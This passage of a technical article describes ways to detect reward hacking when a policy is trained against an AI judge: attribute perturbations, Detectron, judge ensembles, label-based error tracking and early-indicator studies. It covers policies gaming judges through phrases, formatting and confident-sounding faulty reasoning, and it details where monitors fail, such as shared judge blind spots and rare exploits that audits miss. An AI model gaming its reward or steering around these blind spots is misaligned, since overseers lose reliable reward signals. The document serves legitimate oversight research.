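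The team would start by measuring simple attributes in both sets of outputs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses counts of characters and line breaks, and a program could also count phrases. A language model could then read samples of old and new responses and describe differences that the counts would miss. This would produce a list of attributes that had become more common, whatever the reason.

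Next, the team would remove each attribute from new responses, add it to old ones and have the judge score the results. If the policy had started ending its answers with "I hope this helps" and the judge ignored the phrase, the scores wouldn't change and the team could drop the phrase from the list. If the scores did change, people would rate a sample of edited pairs to check whether the judge's bonus was deserved. An attribute that has become more common and earns an undeserved bonus fits the definition of an exploit, except that the team wouldn't yet know whether training caused the increase.

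In a long list of attributes, some will look important by chance. Among 100 that the judge ignores, about five would have a p-value below 0.05. Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets stricter cut-offs to limit the expected share of false discoveries. The team should also test the attributes on responses that it did not use to find them, because the differences that stand out in one sample are partly due to chance.

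The method would work best for features that a rewriter can add or remove cleanly, such as phrases, layout and tone. It would work less well on a policy that had learned to make faulty reasoning sound careful. A language model comparing old and new answers might report only that the new ones were more thorough. Removing the careful tone would show that the judge rewards it, but people may reward it too unless they take the time to check the reasoning.

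## Can a monitor test for harm instead of change?

A team that monitors training wants to know whether the judge is still accurate, and a change in the policy's outputs is only indirect evidence of that. Some tests check accuracy more directly by searching for other models that fit the old labels but disagree with the judge on the new outputs. Others track the judge's error rate with a small number of new human labels.

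### Detectron

Ginsberg and colleagues designed their test, Detectron, to find harmful covariate shift. In covariate shift, a classifier's inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. The shift is harmful if it may make the classifier less accurate. Training a policy against the judge causes covariate shift, because it changes the responses but not the score that careful raters would give to any one of them.

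The test needs a batch of new, unlabelled examples. The team trains a copy of the classifier to give the correct labels on the old data and to contradict the original classifier on the new batch. With 50 new examples, each one counts 1/51 as much as an old example, so contradicting all 50 counts less than getting one more old example right. The team then sets aside the new examples that the copy contradicted and trains another copy on the rest, up to five copies in all. Training stops early if a copy's accuracy on held-out old data falls by more than 5%. The disagreement rate is the share of new examples that at least one copy contradicted.

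A flexible model can memorize a few disagreements even when the data hasn't changed. To find out how many to expect, the team repeats the procedure 100 times, replacing the new batch with unseen batches of old data. The monitor flags the new batch if its disagreement rate is higher than in 95% of those runs.

The table gives the power at a 5% false alarm rate of a version that measures how uncertain the classifiers' combined predictions are. "Best other" is the strongest of seven alternatives, including MMD with a learned kernel, a discriminator and Mahalanobis distance.

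| Shift | Classifier's performance | Detectron, 10 examples | Best other, 10 examples | Detectron, 50 examples | Best other, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | Accuracy fell from 87% to 77% | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | Accuracy fell from 93% to 81% | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart patients in other countries | AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

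With ten examples, Detectron did far better than the alternatives on tissue images but hardly better on photographs. On the heart data, the discriminator matched Detectron at about 40 examples. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) likewise describes Detectron as strongest with fewer than 100 samples. Detectron's advantage with small samples matters less for monitoring a policy, because a team can generate thousands of unlabelled outputs.

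It matters more whether Detectron avoids raising an alarm when a change is harmless. These results can't show whether it does, because all three shifts in the table made the classifier worse. The theorem behind the test doesn't establish it either, since it proves only that enough disagreement implies a change in the inputs.

In the earlier example, the judge looks only at headers. Headers and sound reasoning always went together in the old answers but never do in the new ones. A copy of the judge can match every old label by relying on reasoning instead, and it will then contradict the judge on every new answer. Detectron correctly raises an alarm. But if the judge had relied on reasoning all along, a copy could rely on headers, and Detectron would raise an alarm even though the judge was right about every answer. An alarm therefore means that the old labels don't determine how to judge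 the new answers.

A flexible model can also disagree with the judge where there is no real doubt. Suppose the policy starts ending every answer with "I hope this helps". A copy could learn to reverse its verdict whenever that phrase appears. It would still be right about the old answers, which never contain the phrase, but would contradict the judge on every new one. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that more kinds of shift count as harmful when the models are more flexible. In the extreme case, Detectron becomes another discriminator test.

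*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) pursues the stricter goal of a statistic that needs no labels and changes if and only if the model gets worse. The headers example shows why this requires assumptions beyond the data. The old labels are equally consistent with raters who value headers and with raters who value sound reasoning.

### Applying Detectron to a judge

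No published study seems to have used Detectron to monitor a judge during reinforcement learning. The easiest case would be a reward model that compares two answers, because choosing the better one is binary classification. A team would train copies of this judge to match the human choices on old pairs and to reverse the judge's choices on pairs from the current policy.

Detectron is harder to apply to judges that give scores. Ginsberg and colleagues tested it only on classifiers and left numerical predictions to later work. A team could treat each score from 1 to 10 as a category, but *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that with more than two categories, Detectron's method of training for disagreement is flawed. Turning the scores into pairwise choices avoids this flaw.

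A prompted judge's grading instructions aren't based on labelled examples, and a team that rents the judge can't train a copy of its weights. The team could instead train an open model on the calibration labels and use it to search for disagreement, but the result would apply to the open model, which may have different weaknesses from the judge.

Computation is another obstacle. The 100 baseline runs require up to 500 fine-tuned copies, though the team can train these before policy training starts. Each checkpoint then requires up to five more. In one experiment on photographs, about ten batches of training were enough to separate new data from old almost perfectly, so each copy may need little training. It is unclear whether that holds for a judge with billions of parameters.

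Detectron can also miss an exploit if the copies cannot represent what the judge overlooks. In a toy example by Ginsberg and colleagues, the true boundary between two classes is curved, but the models can learn only straight boundaries. Every straight boundary that fits the old data classifies the new data the same way, so Detectron finds no disagreement. Likewise, if a reward model's features don't distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that sounds confident, lightly fine-tuned copies may not learn to distinguish them either.

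### Judges that share mistakes

A simpler approach is to have several judges score the same outputs and track how much they disagree. The difference between two judges' scores for a response is the difference between their errors:

J₁(y) − J₂(y) = b₁(y) − b₂(y)

If five judges all overrate a formatted answer by two points, they will agree on the wrong score. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement between judges can reveal errors specific to each judge but not errors they all share.

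Early work on this question used ensembles (groups of reward models) mainly to supply the reward rather than to monitor a run. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles reduce overoptimization. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) was less hopeful. For each task and model size, it trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data but disagreed much more about outputs selected with the help of one of them. Their rankings also diverged as reinforcement learning continued, especially under a weak KL penalty, so growing disagreement can be a useful warning.

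But the same study found five exploits that ensembles did not prevent. On a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists, whether the reward came from the full five-member ensemble or from any of three members alone. On a summarization task, the policy trained with the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before. The researchers suggest that ensembles underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data because all the members extrapolate in the same way. They did not collect human ratings of the lists, so some of the increase may have been an improvement.

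Those reward models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, but current judges also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors on pairs of answers with known labels. Among ten judges built from five open models, it averaged 0.21. For the precision of their average error rate, n judges with average correlation ρ are equivalent to

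n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent judges, which comes to about 3.5 for these ten.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose two judges with that correlation each get 8% of pairs wrong. When one errs, the other makes the same mistake about 60% of the time, so comparing their verdicts reveals only about 40% of each judge's mistakes.

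Adding a weaker judge helps less than its independence suggests. Errors by frontier and open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and the open models got 34% of pairs wrong on average. An open model with that error rate would contradict the stronger judge on about 55% of the stronger judge's mistakes, but also on about a third of its correct verdicts. Only one disagreement in eight would reveal a mistake by the stronger judge.

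Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared errors about as often as judges from the same company. The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same company, but also that more accurate models shared more errors. In a small test in *STRIVE* (2026), all 11 versions of an AI evaluator disagreed with people on the same 5 of 30 items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

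These studies used stored examples, but *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against several evaluators at once on school mathematics, where the researchers could check the answers. Accuracy improved and then fell, while the reward from the evaluators kept rising. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators approved even though the solutions were wrong. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a related problem in which doubts shared by the judges lead the trained policy to refuse, and using a panel of judges does not fix this.

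### Tracking the error rate with labels

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the errors that judges share. A team that collects these labels can also use them to measure the judge's error rate directly.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, provide a way to do this as labels arrive. The team first chooses a tolerance, such as a rise of 5 percentage points. It uses the calibration set to calculate an upper confidence bound on the old error rate. After each new label, or each batch, it calculates a lower confidence bound on the new error rate. The alarm sounds when

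lower bound on new error rate > upper bound on old error rate + tolerance

The bounds make no assumption about how the outputs have changed, so the test works equally well for a new topic, a new format or an exploit. Changes that leave the error rate within the tolerance do not count as harmful, however large they are.

The lower bound must hold no matter how often the team checks it. An ordinary test has a 5% false alarm rate only if the team runs it once. If the team runs separate 5% tests at 20 checkpoints and the judge's error rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. The team can therefore check after every label and still keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%.

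One experiment used images of handwritten digits that were blurred, shifted or covered with zigzags, and set the alarm's tolerance at 10 percentage points. All three changes were easy to see, and a generic detector could have flagged them all. Only the shifted images consistently set off the alarm, even though shifting looks to a person like the least harmful of the three changes.

When the outputs keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate over all the labels so far, so old labels can hide a recent rise. Suppose the judge's error rate is 10% for the first 500 labels and then jumps to 30%. The average doesn't reach 20% until the team has collected another 500 labels. Starting a new test at each step avoids this, but then some false alarms are inevitable in a long enough run. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026)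 builds on this approach and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner.

### How many labels a check requires

A single check can be fairly inexpensive. Suppose people overrule 10% of the judge's verdicts on the calibration set, and the team wants to detect a rise to 20% with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. With an error rate p, each label has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at 10% and 0.4 at 20%. The number of randomly chosen outputs that people need to label is about

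n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 69

The formula is approximate. With 69 labels, the team would sound the alarm at 12 or more errors, which gives a false alarm rate of 4% and a power of 75%. With 78 labels and an alarm at 13 or more errors, the power is 81%.

The calculation assumes that the team knows the old error rate. If the team has estimated that rate from 1,000 calibration labels, it needs about 73 new labels, or about 157 if it has only 100 calibration labels.

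Rarer errors and smaller increases take many more labels to detect:

| Old error rate | New error rate | Random labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 69 |
| 10% | 15% | 250 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |

A random audit is therefore a poor way to find an exploit that is rare but serious. If a policy gives dangerous medical advice in one answer out of 1,000 and the judge approves it, a random sample of 69 answers will contain no such advice 93% of the time.

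Mistakes by the human raters also increase the number of labels needed. Suppose a rater gives the wrong label 10% of the time, whether or not the judge is right. True judge error rates of 10% and 20% then appear as 18% and 26%, and the team needs about 157 labels instead of 69. If three raters label each output independently and the majority decides, about 88 outputs are enough, but that takes 264 ratings, so labeling more outputs once is more efficient under these assumptions.

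This works only for random mistakes. If hurried raters and the judge both accept faulty reasoning because it has a careful tone, the raters' labels will match the judge's verdicts no matter how many the team collects. For those outputs, a few labels from experts who check the reasoning are more useful than many quick ones.

A team can also save labels by checking mainly high-scoring outputs, where overrated answers are likely to be most common. Suppose the judge's error rate rises from 10% to 40% in the top-scoring tenth of outputs and stays at 10% in the rest. The overall rate rises only to 13%, and a random sample of all outputs would need about 670 labels to detect the change. A random sample from the top tenth would need only 13 labels, with an alarm raised if four or more showed errors.

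The old error rate has to come from the top tenth of the calibration set too. High-scoring answers usually include a larger share of overrated ones even when the policy has not changed, so comparing the new top-scoring answers with all the old answers could cause a false alarm. Sampling only from the top would miss an exploit that lifts terrible answers to average scores. Late in training, when nearly all scores are close to the maximum, selecting the highest ones may not help.

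One compromise is to take half of the labels from the top tenth and half from the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, the team multiplies the top group's error rate by 0.1 and the other group's by 0.9, and adds the results. If both groups have an error rate of 10%, 200 labels split this way give an overall estimate about as precise as 122 labels drawn at random would. In exchange, the team gets a much more precise estimate for the top group, where exploits are most likely.

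### Early indicators

Even an accurate audit detects an exploit only after it has become fairly common. In *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation*, the research organization EleutherAI tried to predict exploits earlier. The experiments used coding problems with deliberately flawed checking programs, so the evidence is not about AI judges. Each type of exploit used a different flaw, such as a program accepting any code that contained a particular phrase.

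Measuring a very rare behavior by ordinary sampling takes a huge number of attempts, so EleutherAI used importance sampling. Its researchers began the model's reasoning with text that made an exploit more likely, let the model continue, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text by itself. Suppose an opening leads to an exploit 20% of the time, but the model would write that opening only once in a million attempts. The opening then adds 0.2 × 0.000001, or one in five million, to the estimated rate.

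The openings came from a copy of the model that the researchers had trained to write exploits without reasoning. When they let this copy reason, its reasoning often led to exploits while still resembling the original model's.

The estimates were far too low early in training:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
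| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The last estimate is above 100% because a few samples with very large corrections can dominate the average. The openings steered the model towards deliberate exploits, but most of the early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits came from reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". A low estimate from this method is therefore not evidence that exploits are rare.

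The trend was more informative than the estimates. The slope over the first few checkpoints ranked all six cases in which the exploit rate later exceeded 10% above all ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models that the researchers had not trained on exploits, which made them easy to tell apart. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Their earlier EleutherAI post, *Investigating reward hacking*, reported that getting models to learn exploits through reinforcement learning was harder than expected.

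*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies the question with real AI judges and reinforcement learning. Before training, it records predictions about which loopholes the policies will exploit. Every ten training steps, it counts the wrong answers that follow a known pattern and win the judge's approval. It measures the rise from the starting rate, so the judge's initial errors do not count as exploits.

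The researchers fine-tuned the policies for the main runs before training them against a judge. They also trained a policy without this preparation against a judge chosen as a positive control. That policy produced only 5 responses with the listed patterns in 76,800 samples, and no exploit became common. This fits the earlier odds calculation, in which a very rare feature can stay rare even when the judge rewards it. Like EleutherAI's method, this one starts from a list of known exploits.

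### Putting the tests in order

The tests complement each other because they miss different exploits. Before training, the team should run them on a separate batch of old responses to learn what readings to expect and which attributes the judge already rewards. At each checkpoint, the team can work through four steps, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
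|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Generic test for gross change | Near-empty answers, gibberish, mass refusals and large changes in length | Small edits that the judge overrates, and whether a change is harmful | Little computation and no labels, apart from reading some outputs after an alarm |
| 2. Test on the judge's features | Responses that the judge represents unusually, or equal scores given for different reasons | Differences that the judge's features do not represent, and whether unusual answers deserve their scores | Access to the judge's weights, some computation, and labels for the flagged responses |
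| 3. Attribute perturbations | Phrases, layouts and tones that raise the judge's score | Attributes that nobody proposes, and faults that survive rewriting | Two rewrites and two scores per response, plus perhaps 200 human-rated pairs for each suspicious attribute |
| 4. Small random human audit | Any common error that raters can recognize, whatever its cause | Rare errors, small increases and mistakes that raters share with the judge | About 70 to 80 labels to detect a rise from 10% to 20% |

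The team should set the generic test's threshold by the size of the change rather than by statistical significance. When the test raises an alarm, someone should read a few dozen outputs before the team runs more tests.

The next two steps help decide what people should examine. A test on the judge's features, such as InfoRM's outlier test, can select individual responses for labelling. Attribute perturbations can find exploits that the audit would miss. For example, if judge errors have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the audit would require about 540 random labels to detect a formatting exploit that adds 0.15 points to the average error.

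A second judge could also choose which responses to label, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an earlier study of language reward models in which picking examples by the models' disagreement worked no better than picking them at random.

The team should run the random audit at every checkpoint where it relies on the judge, even if no other test flags a problem. The audit is the only step that measures how often the judge is wrong across the policy's outputs. The team should label responses flagged by the earlier steps separately, because adding them to the random sample would overstate the judge's error rate.

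At 69 labels per checkpoint, 20 checkpoints require 1,380 labels. Keeping the chance of any false alarm during the run to about 5% would require a stricter cut-off and about 139 labels at each checkpoint, or 2,780 in total. A sequential test can combine evidence from several checkpoints, which may reduce the total if the error rate rises gradually.

If the audit finds that the judge has become less accurate, the team should stop training against it and keep the last checkpoint that passed. The team can use the new labels to retrain the judge or revise its instructions, but it then needs a fresh calibration set to check the revised judge. It also has to repeat the perturbation tests, because the revised judge may reward different attributes. The team should keep the measurements from all four steps out of the policy's reward, because a test can become unreliable when it is used as a training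 signal.
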